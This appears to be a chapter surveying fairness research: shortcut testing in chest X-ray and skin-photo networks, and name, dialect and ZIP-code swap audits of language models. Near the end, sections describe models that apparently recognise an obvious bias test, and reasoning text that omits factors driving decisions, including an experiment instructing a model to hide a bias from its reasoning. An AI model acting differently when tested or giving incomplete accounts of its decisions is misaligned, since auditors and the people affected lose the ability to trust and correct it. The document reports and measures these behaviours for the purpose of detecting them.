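In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) propose a direct test of whether a model uses the group information it encodes. They train many versions of the same network that encode a group more or less strongly, and check whether the versions with stronger encoding are also less fair. Their main example is age and pleural effusion, using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

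They start by giving the network a second output, or head, that predicts the patient's age from the same internal state as the diagnosis. Training software improves a network by working out how a small change in each weight would alter the error (the gradient) and then moving the weight in the direction that reduces it. For the shared feature extractor, Brown and colleagues combine the gradients from the two heads:

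change in shared weights ∝ −(gradient of diagnostic error + λ × gradient of age error)

Training with a positive λ makes age easier to read from the internal state, and training with a negative λ makes it harder, even though the age head is still learning to predict age. When λ is zero, the age head has no influence and the result is an ordinary diagnostic network. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of λ between −0.1 and +0.1 and trained five networks at each value from different random seeds, for a total of 125.

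To measure how strongly each network encodes age, they fit a new final layer to the frozen network, as in the test described earlier, and record its average error in years. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age has an error of 6.4. The ordinary effusion networks had an error of 11.9, so they encoded age weakly. The errors of the 125 networks covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

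Unfairness here means that error rates change with age. Brown and colleagues fit two curves for each network, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without it:

log-odds that the network flags the patient = α + β × age

The unfairness score, called separation, is the average absolute value of the two β values. A score of zero means that neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate rises or falls steadily with age. A score of 0.01 means that the odds of being flagged change by about 10.5% per decade of age. The score would miss a network that did badly for both the youngest and the oldest patients, because a single β can only describe a steady trend.

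Finally, they compute the rank correlation between age error and unfairness across the networks, excluding any with a diagnostic AUROC below 0.8. A larger age error means that a network encodes age more weakly, so if information about age is causing the unfairness, networks with larger age errors should be fairer. A negative correlation therefore indicates a shortcut.

### Age and fluid around the lungs

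In the original data, patients with effusion were only about three years older on average than patients without it. To see how the test's results change when the link between age and effusion is stronger or absent, Brown and colleagues made two more datasets by leaving out some of the images. For the skewed one, they mostly dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced one, they made patients with and without effusion about equal in age.

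| Dataset | Average age with and without effusion | AUROC of ordinary networks | Unfairness of ordinary networks | Correlation between age error and unfairness, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 and 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Skewed | 55.8 and 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 50.1 and 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test worked as it should, since the correlation was strong where the researchers had introduced a link between age and disease and disappeared where they had removed the link.

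The comparison between datasets also shows that networks can encode age about equally strongly yet differ widely in unfairness, so a measurement of encoding alone could not distinguish them. Brown and colleagues selected networks with similar age-prediction errors, of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Average unfairness was 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the skewed data, 24 times as much. If a network detected half of all effusions in 50-year-olds and its detection rate rose with age, it would detect about 59% of effusions in 60-year-olds at an unfairness of 0.0384, and 50.4% at 0.0016.

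The effusion result is much weaker in the original data. The rank correlation is −0.224, so age encoding accounts for about 5% of the variation in the fairness ranking, compared with 45% in the skewed data. The correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but Brown and colleagues tested three labels, and it only just passes the usual correction for multiple tests. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they found no link in the original data. For a general label of "abnormal", networks that encoded age more strongly were fairer, and Brown and colleagues suggest that those networks used age too little. In the skewed data, all three labels showed a clear shortcut.

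Brown and colleagues also tried the method on images of handwritten digits with a small red or green square added, whose colour stood in for the sensitive attribute. The networks classified each digit as below 5 or not. When colour and answer were strongly linked, the test reported a shortcut in all 50 runs. When the link was weak and the networks did not need colour, it reported a shortcut in 3 of 50 runs, about the rate expected by chance.

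### What counts as a shortcut

Older people get some diseases more often, so a model that uses age may be right to do so. Brown and colleagues therefore call an effect of the sensitive attribute a shortcut only if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable.

That decision matters a lot. As in the example of faint and dense shadows, a model that correctly gives older patients higher scores because they are more often ill will have unequal error rates, so its unfairness score will be above zero. Weakening its encoding of age would lower that score, just as it would if the model were using age as a shortcut. Only the loss of accuracy would show that the model had been using age for a good reason. In the original effusion data, networks with weaker age encoding were slightly fairer but also less accurate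 overall, so whether to call this a shortcut is debatable.

The gain in accuracy also depends on who is in the test data. Networks trained on the skewed data had the highest AUROC in the table, which suggests that age was useful, but they did worse on test patients with a different mix of ages. Brown and colleagues call the gain spurious. A user who tested only on patients selected in the same way as the training patients would have mistaken it for a real improvement.

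The verdict also depends on the fairness measure. Brown and colleagues compare error rates among patients with the same disease status because age may be a cause of the disease. For race, which they assume is not a cause, they suggest it may be more appropriate to require that predictions be unrelated to the group. The test itself does not establish that assumption, and someone who rejected it could reach a different verdict about the same networks.

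### Race and enlarged hearts

Brown and colleagues next looked at race and cardiomegaly in CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, comparing only Black and White patients. The label was present for 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients. They measured the encoding of race by AUROC. A higher AUROC means stronger encoding, so this time a shortcut would produce a positive correlation, and they found one of 0.469 across 123 networks. Some of the networks with weaker encoding were fairer than the ordinary ones and just as accurate, so this case fits the definition of a shortcut better than effusion does.

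There is still reason for caution because all the networks were tested on the same patients, and a held-out set contained only 209 images from Black patients with cardiomegaly. The p-value, below 0.001, accounts for differences between networks but not for the possibility that these patients were unusual.

Age may also be involved. White women with cardiomegaly in the training data were about five years older than White women without it, and the difference was similar for White men. Among Black patients, the difference was only about two years for women, and men with cardiomegaly were slightly younger than men without it. A network that used age as a sign of cardiomegaly would therefore make different errors for Black and White patients. If training to suppress information about race also suppresses some information about age, part of the correlation could come from age.

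### Acne

The acne case is meant to show the opposite outcome, in which a model encodes a group strongly and treats it unequally, but the encoding does not explain the unequal treatment. The model identifies skin conditions from photographs that patients sent to online clinics. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions. The ordinary networks predicted age with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 7.3 years for a network trained to predict age. They were also much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Their unfairness scores ranged from 0.058 to 0.076, with the highest about twice the score of the skewed effusion networks.

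Changing how strongly the model encoded age did not significantly change its unfairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075), although the close connection between acne, age and errors had made a shortcut seem likely. Brown and colleagues conclude that the main cause is probably something other than a shortcut. Acne may look different on older skin, the training data may contain too few older patients with acne, or the diagnoses may be less accurate for them.

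The contrast with effusion is weaker than it sounds, because −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut. Age encoding also stayed close to its ordinary level over a wide range of λ values, which makes an effect harder to detect. The acne model may still have a small age shortcut, but the result makes it unlikely that age information accounts for most of a gap this large. A developer would therefore do better to start by collecting more photographs of older patients with acne.

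### Are racial shortcuts minor?

Some researchers doubt that chest X-ray models rely much on race. Glocker and colleagues found that a network trained on everyday photographs encoded race almost as well as diagnostic networks did. Sutariya and Petersen take this as a sign that racial shortcut learning occurs "only to a minor degree, if at all".

The largest recent study on this side is *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied six existing image networks, one of them trained on the NIH chest X-rays, to 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. Without retraining the networks, they removed one patient characteristic at a time from the internal state by subtracting the part of it that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. Then they refitted the final layer and measured how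 much the diagnostic AUROC fell, averaged over ten findings.

| Characteristic | How well the internal state reveals it (AUROC) | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the model's internal state than race but mattered twelve times as much. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patients' records best predicted its importance, accounting for about half of the variation. Removing race reduced the gap in AUROC between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070.

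This is good evidence that race contributes little to diagnostic accuracy in these networks, but weaker evidence against racial shortcuts. A shortcut, as Brown and colleagues define it, adds little to accuracy, so removing one should lower AUROC only slightly. The unchanged gap is not very informative either, because for a characteristic such as race, the method subtracts the same amount from every member of a group. Apart from the effects of refitting, this cannot change how patients *within* a group rank against each other, which is all that the group's AUROC measures. For example, a network that raised every Black patient's cardiomegaly score by the same amount would have unequal error rates, and removing race would fix them without affecting either group's AUROC. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still predict race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91.

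Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on the Stanford data and did measure error rates. They erased the linear traces of sex, race and age together from the internal states of two medical image networks, then trained small classifiers on what was left. Before the erasure, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 points higher than for the largest age group with the first network and 13.6 points higher with the second. Afterward, these gaps were 5.4 and 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first network, though the uncertainty range included no change, and from 10.6 to 9.6 points with the second. Diagnostic AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

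There is fairly good evidence that demographic information drives some of the age gap in underdiagnosis. The three characteristics were erased together, so the evidence doesn't show that age information alone does this. For race, the question is open. The cardiomegaly result comes from networks trained in full for the task and covers a single finding, chosen because it was unusually common among Black patients. Kim and colleagues averaged over ten findings and left their networks unchanged. A real racial shortcut for cardiomegaly would be compatible with very little use of race elsewhere.

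### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

A hospital might adopt a fairer version of a network if it is just as accurate. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well such corrections work elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients (age, race, sex, and sex with race) and six training methods. Some of the methods give more weight to groups that are small or for which the network performs poorly, and others suppress information about the group, much as a negative λ does.

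In the Boston data, networks that encoded a group more strongly had larger gaps in underdiagnosis, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five reported cases. This is less direct evidence of a shortcut than Brown and colleagues' test provides, because the networks differed in several training settings, any of which could have affected both encoding and fairness. The corrections worked well in Boston, where ordinary networks missed cardiomegaly at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and the best corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUROC.

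Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other places, including Spain and Vietnam. The networks that were most accurate in Boston were also the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as consistently. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and grouping, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. For effusion and age, however, the relationship was almost perfect (0.98).

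In one of their examples, a network trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. When the unchanged network was tested in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men. The gap appeared because the new patients and images affected the network's error rate differently for the two groups.

A hospital choosing a network usually has no data from the other places that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a network using only Boston data, and tested them in 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and grouping. Picking the network that encoded the group least led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A likely reason is that a network can have equal error rates in one hospital because several effects cancel out, whereas a network with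 little information about the group is less affected when the link between group and disease changes. How strongly a network encodes a group may therefore help predict problems that could appear later, even though it is a poor test of what the network is doing now.

Even in Boston, networks with more equal error rates for the "no finding" label tended to have less equal calibration, meaning that a given score corresponded to different risks in different groups. Yang and colleagues also accept that removing all demographic information would be wrong where it has a real causal role, as sex does in breast cancer. In such cases, they say, a model should rely on the characteristic only as much as its true effect warrants. Experiments on the network can't measure that effect, so developers need evidence about the disease itself.

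### Cropping and masking the image

A simpler way to weaken encoding is to remove parts of the picture before training. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried three methods on networks trained with Boston X-rays: masking, which blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them; cropping, which cuts the picture to a rectangle containing the lungs; and evening out the contrast. They trained five networks for each method and tested them on patients from both hospitals.

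| Method | Race AUROC, Boston | Race AUROC, Stanford | Diagnostic AUROC, Boston | Diagnostic AUROC, Stanford | Racial gap in diagnostic AUROC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the AUROC for predicting race at Stanford by 0.03 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Masking lowered the AUROC further but made diagnosis noticeably worse.

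But in Boston, cropping made no difference to how well race could be predicted from the model's internal state. The drop at Stanford may mean only that the cues to race found in cropped Boston images transfer less well to another hospital. The last column also fits poorly with the idea that weaker encoding makes a model fairer. Masking reduced the encoding of race most but did not change the racial gap, while the contrast method did not change the encoding and was followed by a slightly smaller gap. These differences are small and may be noise. The baseline model also encoded race weakly to begin with. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal images and one image per patient, and their race AUROC of 0.64 is far below what Gichoya and colleagues achieved with networks trained to recognise race. Cropping might have a larger effect on a model built less carefully.

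### What the test requires and what it leaves open

Shortcut testing requires training the network many times, and an outside auditor usually cannot retrain a company's model. Erasing information from a frozen network, as Askari and Golnari did, takes much less computation but may leave much of it in place. In one of their networks, a flexible classifier could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly after the erasure. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) describes a method that requires no retraining, but it provides only correlational evidence that a model relies on a cue.

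The test also needs a record of each patient's group, so it cannot detect a shortcut based on something nobody recorded, such as poverty. Each group must have enough patients to measure error rates reliably. If the changes in training barely affect the encoding, a null result is only weak evidence against a shortcut.

Even a clear positive result is evidence only about the model's errors, not about why the data link the group to the disease. The Stanford records could show more cardiomegaly among Black patients because more of them have the condition, perhaps after years of untreated high blood pressure. Or the hospital may X-ray Black patients later in their illness. More of their images may be taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, or the labels may be wrong more often for one group.

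Mottez and colleagues tried to rule out the last possibility by checking how often eight radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays. Disagreement was about equally common for White and Asian patients, so they concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of the racial gaps. But their racial comparison included only 276 White and 51 Asian patients, and no Black patients. Measuring disagreement would also miss any mistake that all eight radiologists made. Comparing the labels with heart ultrasounds, which measure heart size directly, would be a better check.

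## Changing the group cue in the input

An outside auditor who cannot retrain a model can still try an input swap, which only requires sending the model cases and seeing its answers. The auditor changes only one sign of group membership, such as an applicant's name, and records how the output changes. As the loan example showed, this measures how the model responds to the cue, but not why the link exists in the data.

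Most recent swap tests are run on language models, the programs behind chatbots, in tasks such as screening job applicants, approving loans and advising patients. In these tests, the cue to a person's group is usually a name, an address or a way of writing, and each conveys more than group membership.

### From résumés to language models

The method comes from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half of the résumés very White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half very African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African-American-sounding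 names.

In ordinary employment records, Black and White applicants may differ in ways that employers can see but researchers cannot, so a hidden confounder could explain a gap in callbacks. In the experiment, the experimenters randomly assigned names to the résumés, so only the names could explain the gap.

An employer sees each fictitious résumé under one name only, but a program can judge the same application under both. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, set out the logic for a model G that always gives the same output for the same input:

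effect of the cue = G(new cue, everything else) − G(old cue, everything else)

If only the group cue in the input changes, any difference in the output must come from the cue. One study asked openly available models from 2024 what interest rate to offer a Black or a white man with a given credit score. One of them, Mistral v0.3, set higher rates for Black applicants, mostly at scores below 600, and similar rates for both groups at high scores.

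This shows that the model's output depends on the racial label, but not why the model learned to respond that way. Cook and Kazinnik consider two possible sources: prejudiced text in the training data and statistical associations between race and credit outcomes. They see signs that prejudice plays a substantial part, but concede that they cannot cleanly tell which source matters more.

When the cue is a name, swapping it also doesn't show which of the name's associations the model responds to. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of a name's racial associations. Employers might have taken some names as signs of social class, so the researchers used birth records to find the average education of mothers who chose each first name. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and the callback rate.

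### What a name conveys

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers and four language models what 30 names suggested about their owners. The names were chosen to suggest White, Black or Hispanic men and women. The volunteers and models assigned every name to the intended racial group, but they disagreed about social status. The volunteers read Black-coded names, such as Jamal Washington, as lower in status in 56% of their ratings. One model did so in 93% of its ratings, and another never did. No volunteer or model read a White-coded name, such as Greg Walsh, as lower in status.

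Replacing Greg Walsh with Jamal Washington tests different things in different models. In one model, the swap changes the apparent race and, almost always, the apparent class. In another, it changes only the apparent race, judging by the model's answers. If only the first model gave Jamal a lower score, an auditor could not conclude that the two models treat race differently.

Names differ in other ways too. The volunteers found Black-coded names less familiar than White-coded ones (3.01 versus 3.95 on a five-point scale), and they rated people with Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born 95% of the time. Morla and colleagues call a name a "bundle" of such signals and do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race.

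They then tested whether names changed decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, the groups ranked in a consistent order only in some of the hiring tests. In those tests, White men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale.

A penalty for low status would have produced the opposite pattern. The volunteers found White men's names slightly harder to pronounce than the others, which fits the direction of the result. When Morla and colleagues dropped Schroeder, the surname in the hardest name, the direction stayed the same in three of the four affected tests. They do not explain the pattern.

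### Associations that do not affect decisions

A model can associate a name with low status without using that association in a decision, just as an X-ray network can encode race without using it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly linked to the country's elite. The study compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. The rare names were a check that models were not just responding to unusual names.

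Eight models first predicted a person's university and type of school from the surname alone, by dividing 100 probability points among options of differing prestige. They then scored 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the surname changed between versions of each profile. The table shows the two models with the strongest associations and the two with the weakest.

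| Model | Extra probability of high status for elite surnames (points) | Effect of an elite surname on the decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Both comparisons are with common surnames. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across all eight, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20 and not significant, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The profiles contained clear evidence of merit, which may have limited the influence of any stereotype.

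One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores to profiles with surnames than to anonymous ones. The drop was 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common names and 5.8 for rare ones. An auditor who compared only common-surname profiles with anonymous ones could mistake this general effect for discrimination against ordinary families.

### Different cues for the same group

A model may respond differently to a name than to another sign of the same group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit statement, a record of earlier conversations, or African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In the dialect version, for example,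 "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

For each request, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without any cue. They then checked whether different cues for a Black user moved the same answers in the same direction. Names and explicit statements had fairly similar effects, with a correlation of 0.84. The effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other cues.

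Within a single type of cue, signalling a Black user and signalling a White user had almost the same effect (0.98). Some of this similarity must come from the cue's format, because names and explicit statements both appeared in an added line of stored information about the user, and such a line could change a model's answers whatever it contained.

The choice of cue also affected which group appeared to have an advantage. Tonneau and colleagues compared Black and White users in nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, at least two cues gave statistically significant differences in opposite directions. If we take the direction most cues agreed on as correct, an audit with a single cue would have got the direction wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. With so many requests, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so some of these reversals may not matter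 in practice. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also found that disparities depended on the cue, and that very explicit cues had stronger effects.

One reason is that the models often fail to infer race from the subtler cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race and allowed it to answer "unknown", it identified 99% of the explicitly Black users as Black. It did so for 9% to 36% of those with Black-coded first names, depending on the list of names, and for fewer than 2% of those whose only cue was a record of earlier conversations. The models that Morla and colleagues tested identified race every time, but the prompts gave full names without other context. An auditor should therefore measure how often a model infers race from a cue in the same kind of prompt that the test uses.

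A cue can also change the output without any sign that the model has inferred race. OLMo-2, a small model, never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. It may have been responding to the grammar or the informal style. A Black user who writes in the dialect gets different advice whether the model is responding to race or to style, but the remedy may differ, because training a model to disregard race might not change how it responds to informal grammar.

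### An audit of pain treatment

American doctors give Black patients less treatment for pain than White patients, and language models might learn to do the same from medical text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The study used six cases of its own and, for most configurations, 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, covering four racial groups and both sexes. The case either stated the identity or signalled it with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

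Young and Matthews compared each identity with a White man in the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. The results for opioids are less conclusive, because the study could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often some models offered them. Under a less strict correction, applied within each configuration, six differences were significant, and all favoured Black patients, with higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids.

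Their first experiment tested four of the models. One of them, Ministral 3, changed its decision on strong opioids 16% of the time when they sent it the same prompt twice, and 19% of the time when the second prompt gave the patient a name from another group. An auditor who looked only at the second figure might blame race or sex for changes that were mostly random.

Testing only one name can also mislead. On average, Gemma 3 rated the pain of a White man called Greg Baker 0.13 points lower than that of other patients, but the pain of a White man called Todd Walsh only 0.01 points lower. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the study would have seemed to show a small bias against White men.

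Morla and colleagues describe a subtler mistake they made in an early draft. They compared the range of scores among six groups, from lowest to highest, with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for a substantial disparity. But six random numbers have a larger range, on average, than two from the same distribution. For a normal distribution, the average range is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two, so chance alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25.

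### When the model can tell that it is a test

Models might also behave unusually well in an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models could declare a tie, and did every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what an obvious test like this was for, they usually said fairness or bias. The ties are uninformative because a tie is also the sensible answer for four otherwise identical applications.

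Vohra and Ravikiran hid the purpose of their test by having models rank applications of different quality, with the names rotated among them. They also had the models rate applications and make yes-or-no decisions one at a time. They found no significant difference between racial groups in hiring, lending or triage after correcting for 36 planned comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any group's names did in the disguised rankings. The results rule out all but a very small ranking penalty for Black-coded names in hiring, but are less precise for lending and triage.

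### Same symptoms, different ZIP code

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, varied signs of wealth instead of race and found much larger effects. Each prompt described the same patient, with a constant headache for two weeks, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull and need urgent evaluation. Some prompts added a sentence about the patient's insurance, job or housing, and others added only a US ZIP code.

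All three models in the study sent patients to the emergency room at different rates depending on the circumstances the patients described. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients who said they lived in one of the nicer areas and 73% of those who said they lived in public housing. Its average rating of symptom severity stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and all of those without insurance. Each percentage comes from only 30 responses.

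For Gemini, a ZIP code alone was enough to change the advice.

| City | Median household income in the two ZIP codes | Share sent to the emergency room, richer ZIP code | Share sent, poorer ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $158,677 and $24,086 | 60.7% | 76.7% |
| Washington | $140,996 and $58,296 | 63.3% | 76.0% |
| Bay Area | $242,006 and $52,049 | 58.0% | 70.7% |
| Houston | $229,267 and $39,211 | 58.0% | 68.0% |
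| Philadelphia | $99,644 and $31,034 | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Chicago | $125,675 and $34,030 | 70.0% | 77.3% |

The average gap was 11.4 points. For Claude it was −0.1 points, and for GPT-5.4-mini it was 2.0 points with no consistent direction. Wong concludes that only Gemini acts on wealth that it has to infer from a ZIP code.

The other two models' answers may have varied too little to show an effect. A gap as small as Claude's could have the reported p-value of 0.31 only if almost all of Claude's answers were the same. The same calculation for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that about 98% of its answers were the same. Both models probably recommended the emergency room for nearly every patient, so milder symptoms would make a better test.

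Wong attributes the gap to the models treating poverty as a sign that a patient will struggle to get a follow-up appointment. American emergency rooms have to treat patients whether or not they can pay, so they are the safer choice for someone without a regular doctor. This is plausible, but Wong inferred it from the direction of the effect. ZIP codes also differ in racial make-up and population density, which the study did not control for. Adding "My doctor can see me tomorrow" to every prompt could test the explanation. If the models' assumptions about access to care cause the gap, it should shrink.

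### Is a protective difference bias?

Whether the patient's ZIP code should affect the advice depends on the purpose of the advice. The ZIP code is irrelevant to judging medical danger, but if the model is supposed to get the patient examined in time, access to care matters, and doctors often take it into account. Wong accepts this and claims only that the advice is inconsistent, not that sending poorer patients to the emergency room is wrong.

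There are still good reasons to object to using a ZIP code this way. It describes a neighbourhood, so a well-insured patient in the South Bronx gets advice suited to someone else. Similarly, the young hospital worker loses a loan because other people who use their cards at night have unsteady jobs. A doctor who made the same assumption about the patient could say so, and the patient could correct it, but Gemini's written reasons left the assumption out.

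Wong's strongest point is that these symptoms need urgent evaluation in any patient, yet Gemini recommended the emergency room for only 58% to 72% of patients from the richer ZIP codes. The prompt contains no evidence that this patient can get an urgent appointment elsewhere, even if wealthy patients generally can. If the emergency room is the right advice for everyone with these symptoms, Gemini is biased in the sense used here, and it fails wealthier patients most often.

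Wong also told the models to disregard the patient's job, insurance and address, and to rate urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. This roughly halved Gemini's ZIP code gap, to 5.8 points. But the second instruction would tend to send more patients of every kind to the emergency room, which could narrow the gap even if ZIP codes influenced the model as much as before.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

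Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may take this text as an explanation of the decision. In Wong's study, none of Gemini's 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. Someone who read only the reasoning would not have discovered that the ZIP code affected the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their system takes a set of applications, such as requests for loans, and a model that accepts or rejects them. It works as follows:

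1. The system sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes concepts that might affect decisions, such as the applicant's gender or a formal writing style.
2. A language model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it. Another model rejects concepts whose two versions also differ in other ways.
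3. The model under test decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of cases, the system drops that concept.
4. The model under test decides on both versions of a growing number of applications, and the system counts how often the two decisions differ.
5. The system reports a concept if it has a statistically significant effect and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

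For the significance test, the system uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. Let b be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the concept, and c the number it accepts only without it. If the concept has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion than when the same applicant belonged to a majority one. The reported p-value, about one in a million, implies that roughly 224 of the 2,500 applications were approved only with the minority religion and 131 only with the majority one. The test statistic is the squared difference between these counts divided by their sum, 93² / 355, or about 24. In a single test, a value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

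However, the system tests many concepts, and if 50 of them had no effect, two or three would still pass a 5% test by chance. It therefore divides the 5% by the number of concepts (the Bonferroni correction), so with 50 concepts, each would need a p-value below 0.1%. This makes false alarms rare, but it also makes the system miss some small effects.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the effects that the models left out of their reasoning were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The hiring results agree with an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks, who had chosen the groups by hand. The search also found effects nobody had thought to look for. Three models approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient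 in English, and two of them also favoured applications written in a formal tone.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the system by instructing one model to favour or penalise certain applicants. When they told the model to keep this bias out of its reasoning, the system detected it in 85% of cases. When they told the model to state the bias openly, the system correctly left it out of its report every time.

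They use "bias" for any systematic effect of a concept on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A lender might have a good reason to consider some of these concepts. The rewritten applications can also introduce new confounders. For example, one version gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, an unusual combination that might itself affect the decision. The model that checks the rewritten applications rejected 42% of the proposed concepts, but it misses some problems.

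### What silence in the reasoning can show

If changing an applicant's religion changes a model's decisions but the reasoning rarely mentions religion, the reasoning is an incomplete explanation. In the loan example above, Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. The text may not reflect everything that affects the answer, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

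A single response that doesn't mention religion is weaker evidence, because many decisions change by chance. Suppose that all 131 changes in favour of the majority religion were random. Then about 131 of the 224 changes in the other direction were probably random too, and religion made the difference in only about 93 of the 355 pairs, or 26%. In the other pairs, it was correct to leave religion out of the reasoning. Claude's citation rate of 12.4% is well below 26%, so it probably failed to mention religion in some pairs where it mattered. But a model that cited religion exactly when it mattered would do so in only about 26% of pairs, which is below the system's 30% limit, and would still count as silent.

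Reasoning that mentions the group cue can still be incomplete. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely race or gender, sometimes adding that this was irrelevant to the loan. The system counts such a remark as citing the concept and drops the concept from the search, even if it affects the decision. A model can also cite a proxy, such as an activity more common in one group, without naming the group. An auditor therefore needs to run the input swap whatever the reasoning contains.

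If swapping the group cue has no effect on the output, one would expect the reasoning not to mention the cue, but this omission means little when nobody has run the swap.

### Separating the meanings of a cue

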